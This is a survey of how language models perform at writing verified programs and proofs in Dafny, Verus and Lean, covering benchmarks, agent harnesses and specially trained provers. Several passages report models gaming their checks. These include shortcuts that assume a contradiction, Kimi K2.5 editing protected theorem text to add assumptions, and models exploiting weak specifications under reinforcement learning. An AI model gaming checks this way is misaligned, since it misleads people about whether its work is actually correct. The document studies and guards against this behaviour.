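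The Lean scores leave out 4,006 tasks from a collection called FVAPPS. Bursuc and colleagues reported them separately because the tasks' specifications are weaker and easier to satisfy with trivial programs. GPT-5 solved 38% of them, the next-best model solved 13%, and at least one model solved 42%. Including them would have raised the share of Lean tasks solved by at least one model from 27% to about 36%.

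The scores also vary widely by source within each language. In Verus, at least one model solved 78% of the tasks from a set by JetBrains Research, but only 5% of the big-number tasks. In Dafny, the scores on the same two sources were 96% and 48%. A language's average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification was a poor guide to difficulty. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but hard to prove. They think short programs do better partly because the model can make better use of each round of verifier feedback. Another explanation may be that hard problems need longer programs.

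They also tested whether an English description of the task helps when the model already has the formal specification. It made no significant difference on the tasks taken from VERINA, where the Dafny union fell from 87.3% to 86.6% and the Verus union from 46.8% to 37.8%.

Xie and colleagues found that descriptions do help when the model only has to write the code. On their Verus problems, adding the English description to the specification raised GPT-5.5 from 77.4% to 84.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 80.6% to 89.9%. GPT-5.5 did best with the description alone, at 97.5%. When the prompt included a specification, a common error was to copy its ghost types `int` or `nat` into the program, which then did not compile even when the algorithm was right. The two experiments used different models and problems, but they suggest that English descriptions help a model write the program and do little for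 the proof.

### Textbook algorithms with the same specification in each language

Bursuc and colleagues' scores are a weak basis for comparing languages, because the tasks were not the same in each, and a translated specification can be easier or harder than the original. AlgoVeri (Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026) addresses this by using the same preconditions and postconditions for each of its 77 algorithms in all three languages. The set includes sorting, heaps, balanced trees, shortest paths, maximum flow, dynamic programming and Gaussian elimination.

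Many of these algorithms are hard to verify because their correctness depends on a property of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, stays balanced because every path from the root to a leaf passes through the same number of black nodes. Inserting an element may involve several local rearrangements, called rotations. It is relatively easy to prove that one rotation keeps the elements in order, but much harder to prove that the complete insertion restores the tree's balance.

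Most models had up to 15 repair rounds. The second model checks whether a verified program implements the algorithm in the task, and Zhao and colleagues call this check the "semantic filter". It matters because different algorithms can meet the same specification, as bubble sort and merge sort do for sorting. Each cell below gives the share of the 77 problems that passed the verifier, then the share that also passed the filter.

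| Model (repair rounds) | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (15) | 55.8% → 40.3% | 26.0% → 24.7% | 9.1% → 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (8) | 49.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 23.4% → 11.7% |
| GPT-5 mini (15) | 41.6% → 30.5% | 7.8% → 6.5% | 5.2% → 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (15, average run) | 21.0% → 13.5% | 7.7% → 7.0% | 12.6% → 7.0% |

Two kinds of answer passed the verifier but failed the filter. Some used a shortcut, such as assuming a contradiction. Others solved a simpler problem, for instance by implementing union-find (a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group) without the path compression that makes it fast. The verifier correctly accepted the second kind because the specification didn't include any speed requirement. The filtered scores depend on how reliably the judging model detects such answers.

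Every model did best in Dafny. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear. Gemini 3 Flash solved three times as many problems in Verus as in Lean, but GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine in each. GPT-OSS-120B also tied on an average run, although across ten runs it solved more problems in Lean (14.3%) than in Verus (10.4%). Each problem is worth 1.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

Zhao and colleagues argue that success rates on earlier benchmarks were high because those benchmarks included many elementary tasks. GPT-5 mini's Dafny results support this. It solved 66.9% of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks within five attempts, but Dafny accepted only 41.6% of its AlgoVeri answers, even though AlgoVeri allowed more repair rounds. Its Verus rate fell from 16.5% to 7.8%. Its Lean rate was already very low on Bursuc and colleagues' easier tasks and hardly changed on AlgoVeri.

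### Proof-only scores over time

Proof-only tasks have the longest record of scores, so they show best how quickly general models have improved.

DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the hints, such as invariants and assertions, that were removed from 782 Dafny programs. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. Bursuc and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2025 with its original prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%. Their abstract reports progress from 68% to 96%, but the 96% again counts programs solved by any of several models. The gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1 is 21 points, which is still a lot in little over a year.

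The other models in the rerun scored lower. GPT-5, the best of them in Verus and Lean, reached 72% on the 768 programs it attempted. Some models ran on less than half the set, which makes their scores hard to compare. DafnyBench also draws partly on public GitHub repositories, so newer models may have seen some of the complete programs in training.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a much lower starting point. It measures code, specifications and proofs separately on the same problems, so that strength in one doesn't mask weakness in another. Of its 189 Lean problems, 108 are basic ones that the team translated from Dafny, and 81 are harder ones that students formalised for a course on program verification. The median program has nine lines and the median specification four. The evaluation runs the model's code on tests, checks its specification against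 a reference version, and uses Lean to check its proofs.

The best model on *VERINA* in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems and a correct proof for 3.6%, with one trial each. When Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) published the benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations, the best model was OpenAI's o3, with 72.6% for code and 4.9% for proofs, or about nine proofs out of 189. A competent student could write most of the programs in minutes. But a single trial is an especially harsh test in Lean, because the model has to write the whole tactic script without seeing a goal state. When Ye and colleagues let a model revise its proof up to 64 times using Lean's errors, the success rate rose to 22.2%.

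Later runs with general models have done better, though their set-ups differ:

- In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues used VERINA's problems as code-and-proof tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 15.3% of them in Lean within five attempts.
- In January 2026, the blog post *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* described a proof-only run with up to 16 revisions. The result was roughly level with the 11% that specialised provers had reached in the original evaluation. The post's author compares it with o4-mini's 3.6% as though that score had allowed 64 revisions, but Ye and colleagues give it as a single trial. The improvement therefore comes from the extra rounds as well as the newer model.
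- In August 2026, GPT-5.5 reached the 77.2% mentioned in the first section, on code and proof together, but it did so inside an elaborate harness.

VeriContest, which uses Verus, covers a much shorter period. Its problems come from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. The median program has 33 lines of code and needs 94 lines of proof, with 12 loop invariants and 17 assertions. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 solutions by hand. For the rest, they used a coding agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex, and experts reviewed its work. If the agent could not verify a program within 20 minutes, an expert helped it or finished the proof. Xie and colleagues dropped the problem if this took more than another 20 minutes.

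A general model with a good harness and some expert help could thus complete every proof in the benchmark. But when ten models had one attempt at each proof, with a single worked example in the prompt, the best, GPT-5.5, got only 13.8% right, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 13.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 12.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.5%. These four models differed much more on writing specifications, with scores from 17% for Sonnet 4.6 to 57% for GPT-5.5. One wrong line makes a long Verus proof fail completely, which may explain why the strong models' scores on single-attempt proofs were so close.

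By October 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored 49 out of 50 on the longest Verus proofs using a plain repair loop. Serbanuta and colleagues report that the median proof took two attempts, six minutes and 92 cents.

### Repairing a proof or starting again

A researcher who can afford ten answers per problem has two options. The model can start afresh each time, or it can see its last failure with the verifier's errors and try to fix it. Xie and colleagues compared the two on 200 of their problems:

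| Model | Fresh attempts: 1 → 10 | Repair rounds: 1 → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5% → 20.5% | 14.5% → 48.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2.0% → 3.5% | 2.5% → 2.5% |

GPT-5.5 solved 20.5% of the problems in ten fresh attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10.5% chance on every problem, ten would solve about 67%, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems. When it can't find an invariant on the first attempt, it usually can't find it on the tenth either. Error messages give it new information, but each further round of feedback helped less, with the second adding 7 points and the tenth 1.5.

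Weak models gained little or nothing from the error messages. For GLM-4.7-Flash, ten repair rounds were worse than ten fresh attempts. Zhao and colleagues saw the same split on AlgoVeri, where Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny score over 15 rounds but GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. When they fixed the total number of answers GPT-OSS-120B could give, fewer, longer chains of repair did no better than many separate attempts in any of the three languages, and the longest chains often did worse. They suggest that the model made little use of the errors and was in effect drawing another sample each time. A long chain can also tie a model to a bad first idea, which Bursuc and colleagues mention as a possible weakness of their own set-up.

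Zhao and colleagues describe this as a difference between frontier models and open ones. The VeriContest results fit that description less well, because DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, gained more from repair than from fresh attempts at every budget. A model's general ability seems to matter more than whether its weights are open. It also affects how much a harness can add, because a model has to understand a verifier's error messages to use them.

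### Why the languages differ

Solver automation is the most obvious reason for Dafny's lead over Lean. The Opus 4.5 post gives a small example from VERINA, a program that takes an array of at least eight numbers, adds 3 to the element at index 4, and sets the element at index 7 to 516. The theorem is that these two elements have the right values and the rest have not changed. The Lean proof is lengthy, and Opus 4.5 did not find it. According to the post, Dafny's solver would prove the theorem without any hints.

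But automation cannot explain why Dafny is ahead of Verus, since both use Z3. Bursuc and colleagues point instead to the machine-level detail that Verus adds, such as overflow and the split between ghost types and Rust's own. Zhao and colleagues found evidence for this when they sorted Gemini 3 Flash's errors by type over the 15 rounds:

- In Dafny, syntax and type errors mostly disappeared within the first few rounds. What remained were conditions that Dafny could not prove, so the model could work on its invariants.
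- In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds. The model kept using up attempts on writing a legal program.
- In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that do not exist. It also frequently failed to complete a proof even when its lemmas were real.

Models may also make errors in Verus because they were trained on much less of it than of Dafny, which is more than a decade older. More Verus training data would presumably reduce mistakes with type conversions, so error counts alone are not enough to tell whether the language is difficult or just unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the gap should shrink as more Verus code appears, even if the language stays as strict. The Opus 5.5 result fits this explanation, but it could also come from a generally stronger model or one that was trained on the reference proofs.

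A comparison within Lean gives clearer evidence that unfamiliarity makes tasks harder for models. Bursuc and colleagues wrote two sets of tasks from the NumPy documentation. In one set, they wrote the Lean specifications as Hoare triples for `mvcgen`, which was new at the time. The two sets were about equally hard in Dafny, where 78% of the tasks in that set and 76% in the other were solved by at least one model. In Lean, the figures were 7.6% and 52.5%. The two sets contain different tasks, but the gap in Lean is large enough to suggest that the new notation was an obstacle.

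Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics, and the change in the models' ranking between languages fits that suspicion. Claude Opus 4.1 led in Dafny but came fourth in Lean. GPT-5 mini was within a point of the leader in Dafny, but in Lean it solved 5.7% against GPT-5's 17.9%. If the verifier alone caused the gap, the models would probably keep roughly the same order. The changes in order suggest differences in training, but nobody outside the companies can check how much Lean each model was trained on or what it was about.

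Some of Lean's deficit also comes from how researchers ran the tests. Bursuc and colleagues' models got feedback from Lean only after submitting a whole answer, at most five times, whereas a person would see the goal state after each tactic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping specifications the same across languages can make them awkward in Lean. For example, their dynamic-programming tasks define the best solution by comparing all possible ones, rather than using the recursive definitions that suit proofs by induction.

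Models' deficit in Lean can disappear when they can run Lean as often as they like. In Serbanuta and colleagues' main run, Opus 5.5 could do this and had other help too. Their Lean set included 47 of the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest Verus proofs, and Opus 5.5 proved all 65 of the corresponding theorems. It proved 49 of the 50 problems in Verus. The extra help in Lean makes the comparison uneven, but the large gap of 2025 no longer appears on proof-only tasks of this size.

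## Agents built around general models

In a plain repair loop, a model submits a whole answer and reads the verifier's errors. Without changing the model's weights, developers can also let it inspect an unfinished proof, search a library, work on one lemma at a time, or choose among several drafts. The systems below all beat the baselines their developers chose, but some baselines were the same model in a plain loop and others were a single attempt, so the gains are hard to compare.

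### Seeing more of the proof

Unlike a model in the plain loop, an agent writing Lean can run a few tactics, read the goal state, and search Mathlib for a suitable lemma.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) compared two harnesses around Claude Opus 4.5 on proof-only tasks from VERINA. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had tools for querying Lean and searching for lemmas, and proved 136 of the 183 problems that had no known errors. Numina-Lean-Agent proved 159. It wraps Claude Code and adds search by meaning, a tool that drafts the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a "discussion partner" that the model can consult. Claude Code had three separate attempts per problem and Numina had up to three rounds, so a difference in budget may explain part of the gap.

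Splitting a proof into lemmas also helps, because the verifier can accept each piece separately. When Breen and colleagues let GPT-5.5 add its own helper lemmas on DafnyBench, their harness's score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%.

Simple help can greatly improve a weaker model's results. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a very small set of 11 Dafny problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved none without method signatures and the verifier's errors, and nine with them.

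### AutoVerus: draft, refine, debug

When Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoVerus*, built their system, GitHub had fewer than ten Verus projects, far too few to train a model on. They interviewed the developers of Verus instead and wrote what they learned into prompts for GPT-4o. The task is proof only. AutoVerus works in three phases:

1. Draft. GPT-4o writes five versions of the loop invariants, with three short worked examples in the prompt. AutoVerus discards versions that change the code or the specification, corrects simple type errors itself, and ranks the rest by how many functions Verus accepts.
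2. Refine. Four prompts each look for one common mistake: a fact from the precondition missing from the loop, a missing array length, a "for all" over the wrong range, or an invariant that is true only on some passes.
3. Debug. For up to ten rounds, AutoVerus picks one error and sends it to a prompt that experts wrote for that type of error. Type errors come first, then overflow and out-of-range indices, because Verus cannot make progress on the rest until those are gone.

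AutoVerus can also combine drafts that each fail verification. In one program with four loops, the best draft lacked the bound `N < 1000`, so Verus reported a possible overflow. Another draft had the bound but did not state the length of an array, so Verus reported a possible out-of-bounds array index. Verus verified the merged version. After each phase, a long-established procedure called Houdini deletes the annotations that Verus cannot prove and checks whether the rest are enough to verify the program.

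A program that returns the first *n* Fibonacci numbers as 32-bit integers illustrates the debugging phase. Its precondition is that the *n*th number fits in 32 bits.

The draft has a loop invariant that the output list has length *n*, which is false at the start, when the list has two elements. The first repair removes this invariant. Verus then reports that adding the last two numbers might overflow. GPT-4o adds a lemma that later Fibonacci numbers are never smaller than earlier ones, so the sum can't exceed the *n*th number, which fits in the integer type.

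Verus now accepts the loop but not the lemma. The next repair adds intermediate steps, one of which Verus rejects. The following round produces nothing useful. The fifth supplies the missing step from the definition of the sequence and adds a condition that keeps the index from going negative. Like `prefix_sum_le` in the earlier Verus example, the lemma bounds a partial result by the final one.

AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 small Verus functions in up to three runs, 122 of them in the first. The draft phase alone proved 78, refinement added 22 and debugging added 37. The evaluation cost about $37. For comparison, Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o repeatedly for complete proofs, for up to ten minutes per task, and it proved 67. Its prompt included all the expert advice and the answers to four of the benchmark's tasks.

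They also changed parts of the system one at a time:

- On the 37 tasks that needed debugging, a single general prompt that received the full error report solved 17 with the same number of rounds.
- On the 100 tasks that needed only the first two phases, merging the five prompts into one lost seven tasks.
- On the same 100, letting the model choose the best draft, rather than ranking drafts by Verus' results, lost 12.

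These figures probably overstate the value of each part. Yang and colleagues chose the tasks because the full system had solved them, so chance variation between runs could only make the alternatives look worse. Still, the drop from 37 to 17 is large and suggests that GPT-4o made much better use of advice about one error than of a long report.

AutoVerus's results also depended on the underlying model. On a sample of 30 tasks, it solved 26 with GPT-4o, 23 with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 18 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Repeated prompting of GPT-4o alone solved 14, fewer than AutoVerus solved with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

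These results are from 2024. Newer models may need less of this guidance, as Claude Opus 5.5's VeriContest results with a plain repair loop suggest. Yang and colleagues expected to have to change parts of their design as models improved.

### Two harnesses for Dafny

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), built for proof-only tasks, adds three components to a loop of ten attempts. A checker strips the annotations from each answer and rejects it if the remaining code differs from the original. A pruner removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove, then tests whether the remaining ones suffice, so that the model doesn't use attempts repairing unnecessary invariants. The third component is a list of eight general hints, from which the model picks those that fit the failed attempts.

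An expert wrote the eight hints by hand, and none refers to a particular problem. One is to assert that a slice covering a whole array equals the array. The `Total` method needed almost the same `assert` before Dafny would accept it.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DafnyPro solved 86.2% of DafnyBench, about 16 points more than the same model in a plain loop. Banerjee and colleagues attribute about 10 points to its eight hints and 3 to pruning. Another 3.6 came from repairing 70 benchmark programs that did not compile, which improved the test rather than the harness. Such a large gain from eight hints suggests that the model often had the right invariants and lacked only a few facts about how Dafny treats sequences and arrays.

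AxDafny also handles tasks in which the model writes the program. It passes each attempt through three stages:

1. A proposer, which is a general model, writes the complete Dafny file.
2. A reviewer checks that the original conditions are still there and that no command switches off checking. It then runs Dafny, which can sometimes return a concrete counterexample, and has another model look for subtler cheating, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.
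3. A memory module passes on the last attempt in full, along with a short set of notes that a model rewrites after every round to keep the lessons of earlier failures.

The notes address a problem with long repair chains, where old errors either fill up the prompt or drop out of it. Breen and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per problem.

| System and task | Full system | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
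| AutoVerus, 150 Verus proofs | 91.3%, up to three runs | 44.7%, GPT-4o prompted repeatedly |
| DafnyPro, 782 Dafny proofs | 86.2%, ten attempts | about 70%, same model in a plain loop |
| AxDafny, 782 Dafny proofs | 92.7%, 20 attempts | 68.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt |
| AxDafny, 250 Dafny programs with proofs | 56.4%, 20 attempts | 11.6%, GPT-5.5, one attempt |

AxDafny solved almost five times as many of the 250 programs as its comparison run, but both of its comparison runs were single attempts without feedback. The gap therefore includes any gain an ordinary repair loop would have produced. On DafnyBench, Claude Opus 4.1 had already come within four points of AxDafny without AxDafny's harness. Breen and colleagues' main results do not separate the effects of the memory or the second reviewer from the effect of the extra attempts.

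On the code-and-proof tasks, which are competition problems, AxDafny solved 75% of the easy ones, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the competition's own tests. Of the 127 verified programs at the easy and medium levels, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None failed by returning a wrong answer. One cause is that Dafny's sets and maps are slow once compiled to Python. Another is that the specifications don't limit running time, which also allowed impractical programs to be accepted on VERINA and AlgoVeri.

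### Why changing the program can make the proof easier

A program is often easier to prove correct if it follows the structure of its specification. In the list-sum example, plain recursion would have needed neither the Dafny loop's invariant nor the Lean accumulator's more general theorem.

When a program uses an array, the verifier has to check that every index is in range, and most invariants describe all positions up to some point. Using a list avoids the index checks, but the proof usually needs recursive definitions and lemmas about them.

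In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) ran their tests in Why3, a verifier that works much like Dafny and Verus. For each of 73 programming tasks, a language model wrote a specification, which the researchers checked against the task's examples and then kept fixed. The model then wrote four programs, combining arrays or lists with loops or recursion, and finally added the annotations for the proof.

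In one task, the program receives two lists of numbers in descending order and must find the greatest distance *j* − *i* such that *i* is at most *j* and the number at position *i* in the first list is no larger than the number at position *j* in the second. The usual solution moves one pointer along each list. The code is short, but its invariants have to state that no pair already passed beats the best distance so far, and that the skipped positions cannot produce a better pair later. The two array versions verified without repair, while the two list versions each needed two rounds of it.

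Why3 accepted 96 of the 292 programs at first and 154 after two repair passes. At least one version verified for 49 of the 73 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single combination of data structure and control flow. Some of this modest gain may come from having four chances instead of one. The array and list specifications also differ in form, and Yu and Martins did not prove them equivalent.

### Sessions that last hours or days

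The systems described so far work on small functions within a fixed number of attempts. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 37 published algorithms, mostly on graphs, and many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. The algorithms included the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices.

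The agent first turns the published description into pseudocode and a specification. A person reviews both and locks them, along with every definition the specification depends on, because changing a definition could weaken the specification even if the specification's text stayed the same. The agent also writes a Python version of the algorithm and tests it on random inputs.

The workflow then uses the Python version to test each invariant before trying to prove anything. The verifier can reject an invariant even if it is true in every run. If a loop starts at 0 and adds 2 on each pass, the invariant "x is not 5" is always true. But it allows x to be 3, and one pass from 3 gives 5, so the verifier will reject it. Ordinary tests miss this problem because x is never 3 in a real run. The workflow therefore takes states from real runs, alters them in ways the invariants still allow, and executes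 the loop body to check whether the invariants still hold.

After that, the agent proves the conditions one at a time and then tries to verify the whole file, using measurements of solver effort to find the slow parts. It stores successful techniques and past difficulties for use on later algorithms, so the system can improve between tasks without changes to the model's weights.

Wesselink and colleagues show that general models can contribute to much harder proofs than the benchmarks contain. But the supervisor could change the strategy or suggest a proof technique, so the results don't show what the agent could do alone.

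### Three agents on the CLEVER benchmark

CLEVER consists of 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming exercises. To solve a problem end to end, a model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, published in 2025, the best systems did both on one of the 161 problems, with a limit of 600 seconds.

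Sosso and colleagues ran three general-model agents on all 161 problems: Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. All three had the same tools for reading goal states and searching Mathlib, and the same written advice on Lean tactics. Each proof attempt could last one hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware. Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem, so its harness checked for such edits and restored the original text.

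The agents attempted each problem once with a simple prompt and once with a more detailed one. They could also report that a task was impossible if they gave an argument or a counterexample.

| Problems solved | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Program proved against the reference | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Both (CLEVER's end-to-end rule) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
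| Program proved against the agent's own specification, if judged valid (of 157) | 151 | 142 | 118 |

A further prompt, which had Opus 4.6 write several possible specifications, raised its end-to-end score to 59.

The low scores under CLEVER's rule come largely from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong. One reverses the shift in a cipher, so it describes decryption instead of encryption. Another lets a program pass by always returning "false". One of the most common errors was writing "the input is valid and the result is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, the result is correct". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid.

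Defects in fixed parts of the benchmark made four problems unsolvable, including one that is also among the 80. Two of the four would require settling open questions in mathematics. In 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the agents read the English in a different and equally reasonable way. For example, one reference accepts the selected numbers in any order, while the agents required the original order.

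Sosso and colleagues compiled these 81 findings, which include one faulty helper function, from Claude's runs. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted them all. Working independently, at least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi also found fault with the reference in 77 of the 81 cases.

Proving programs correct was a poor way to find these errors, because Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references. Comparing specifications could also miss errors, because CLEVER's equivalence theorem accepts any two specifications that no program can meet. Two of Claude's proofs succeeded for that reason.

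The 151 problems in the last row of the table correspond to the 96.2% in the audit's abstract. That percentage excludes only the four impossible problems and counts a problem as solved if Claude succeeded with either prompt. With the detailed prompt alone, Claude solved 145, or 92.4%. The 96.2% also rests on weaker evidence than the list of errors, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid readings of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments, but CLEVER's developers reviewed only the verdicts on the benchmark.

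Other results on CLEVER are hard to compare with these because Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised prover, attempted only the correctness proofs, and WybeCoder, a 2026 system for programs with loops and mutable variables, used a translated version of the problems.

### From one problem to 59

The audit shows that general models with freely available Lean tools can now complete most of the CLEVER benchmark. The audit can't isolate the tools' contribution because the models, tools and time limits all changed after the original test.

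The longer time limit probably explains only part of the gain. The median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes for Claude and 5.6 minutes for GPT-5.4, both under the original ten-minute limit. Only 2.8% of Claude's attempts and none of GPT-5.4's reached the one-hour limit.

More direct evidence suggests that the harness needs a capable model. To check whether the agents had memorised CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before the benchmark's release, on 16 randomly chosen problems. With the same harness and prompts, it completed 31 of 80 proof tasks, compared with 52 for GPT-5.4. They had first tried Qwen3-235B, an older open model, but gave up because it was too weak for the test to be informative.

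The audit does not include a matching test of the harness, which would run Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on the same problems with only Lean's error messages.

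## Models trained specially to write proofs

Besides building a harness around what a model already knows, developers can train the model further on formal proofs, but they have few examples of verified code to use. Lean's Mathlib contains hundreds of thousands of formalised theorems. The stock of verified code is orders of magnitude smaller, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis from MIT.

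Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, a separate paper from *P3*, that there are also very few plain-English explanations of how to prove that a program meets its specification. Language models learn how to plan mathematical proofs from the explanations in textbooks, competition solutions and online discussions.

Developers can make up for the shortage of training proofs by training a model on feedback from the verifier, or by having stronger models write the missing proofs. Some companies train models on mathematics and rely on what they learn carrying over to code.

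### Practice with the verifier as judge

Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples of correct proofs, because the verifier can check the model's own answers. The MIT thesis applied this to Dafny with open-source models. A script puts the model's answer into a complete program, and the reward depends on whether the program compiles and verifies. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same task several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

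The first runs used tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The reward for verified answers rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs, which the thesis calls specification hacking. Training encourages this because every verified answer earns the reward, even when the program meets the specification only because a condition is missing.

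The thesis then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model see Dafny's errors and try again. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is much smaller than the first but more believable.

A second part of the thesis describes a harness for Lean that splits a proof into subgoals and revises failed attempts, without changing the model's weights. On a pilot set from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, the pass rate was 46.2% with a plain repair loop and 69.2% with the full harness. On VERINA, splitting up the task and revising the proof solved 7 of 42 problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The gain on the pilot set is about as large as the gain from training in Dafny, but the languages and tasks differ too much for the comparison to mean much.

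### How Goedel-Code-Prover scores a plan

Goedel-Code-Prover, released in March 2026, is a small specialised prover with 8 billion weights. It writes only proofs, in Lean. It first splits the theorem into lemmas and then proves them one at a time.

The hard part is telling a good plan from a bad one before anyone has proved the lemmas. Li and colleagues designed a score for this, and they illustrate it with a function that finds the number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. For the list 5, 3, 5, it returns 3. The program has its own helper, `filterlist`, which collects all copies of a given number. The theorem states that the result appears exactly once and that every other number appears twice.

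They measure the difficulty of a statement, *d*, by counting its operators. These include logical ones, such as "and" and "for all", and operations from the program, such as taking the length of a list. The theorem has a difficulty of 18. One plan splits it into two lemmas:

- `filterlist`, applied to the unique number, returns a list with one element (difficulty 7).
- Every other number appears in its `filterlist` exactly twice (difficulty 8).

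For a theorem *G* and lemmas *L*₁ to *L*ₖ, the score *S* is:

```
D = T · log( exp(d(L1)/T) + ... + exp(d(Lk)/T) )

r = max( 1 − D / d(G), 0 )

v = 1 if the plan passes two checks, otherwise 0

S = r · v
```

*D* combines the difficulties of all the lemmas. When the constant *T* is small, *D* is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma. With *T* = 1, the example gives *D* ≈ 8.3 and *r* ≈ 1 − 8.3/18 ≈ 0.54. A larger *T* penalizes extra lemmas more, because *D* for *k* equally hard lemmas is *T* · log *k* more than the difficulty of one. With *T* = 10, the same plan has *D* ≈ 14.4 and *r* ≈ 0.20. A plan that only restates the theorem as a lemma always scores zero, because *D* is at least *d*(*G*).

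A plan counts only if it passes two checks. First, the model has to write a proof of the theorem that uses every proposed lemma, and Lean has to accept it. This shows that the lemmas, if true, are enough to prove the theorem, but they could still be false. For example, a lemma claiming that some list is empty and also has a positive length would prove any theorem but could never be proved itself. Second, a tool called `quickcheck` therefore tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs, and a single counterexample rules out the plan.

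Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed plans, depending on the benchmark. In 32% to 46% of runs, at least one lemma failed the random tests. These tests can still miss a lemma that is false only on unusual inputs.

The score predicts success fairly well. On VERINA, an earlier version that Li and colleagues had not yet rescaled separated the problems the system went on to prove from those it did not with an AUROC of 0.903. This means that comparing the scores of a proved problem and an unproved one identifies the proved one about 90% of the time.

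But counting operators is a crude measure, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also applied it to 32 theorems that people had already split into lemmas. The measure was positive for 9 of the 14 theorems about program correctness and zero for the other five, even though experts had used those splits successfully. It was also zero for the remaining 18 theorems, including ten from pure mathematics, where lemmas can easily be longer than the theorem they help to prove.

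### Training on proofs that general models wrote

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open general model. They collected about 5,000 programming problems, mostly LeetCode-style, and had GPT-5.2 write each one in Lean, revising it until Lean accepted the file and random tests found no violation of the specification. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then wrote the training examples. The team kept only plans with a positive score and proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, which left 281,000 planning examples and 151,000 proving examples. Fine-tuning on these taught Qwen3-8B to plan and to prove.

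The model then went through a short phase of reinforcement learning, with 100 steps on 16 graphics processors. The reward for planning was the score *S*. A proof can only pass or fail, and when the two rewards are simply mixed, the finer-grained planning reward dominates and the model stops getting better at proving. The team therefore kept training it to write proofs from examples. If the model failed several times to prove a lemma, a stronger general model took over, and successful proofs were added to the training data. Lemmas from the model's own plans also became exercises.

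LeetCode training data might include some of the test problems. Li and colleagues removed training problems whose titles or descriptions matched the benchmarks, then compared the remaining code. They found only two close matches among 427 test tasks, both in VERINA, and after inspecting them judged that neither proof would carry over.

Goedel-Code-Prover is a specialised prover, but it learned most of its skill at writing proofs from general models through distillation. Its results therefore depend partly on how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could already write Lean proofs.

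### The search and its results

At test time, the trained model works in two stages:

1. Plan. It takes the open goal with the most operators and proposes lemmas for it. If the plan passes both checks, the lemmas replace the goal. This goes on for up to 128 rounds, or until another plan would leave more than 32 open lemmas.
2. Prove. It writes a proof of each remaining lemma, reads Lean's errors and revises, for up to 128 rounds per lemma.

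Each problem had a 30-minute limit and counted as solved if any of 32 independent runs succeeded. The system proved 68.8% of the VERINA problems, 54.0% of CLEVER and 62.3% of AlgoVeri. In total, it proved 265 of the 427 tasks, or about 62%. The average proof had about 14 lemmas and 154 lines, and the longest had 680 lines.

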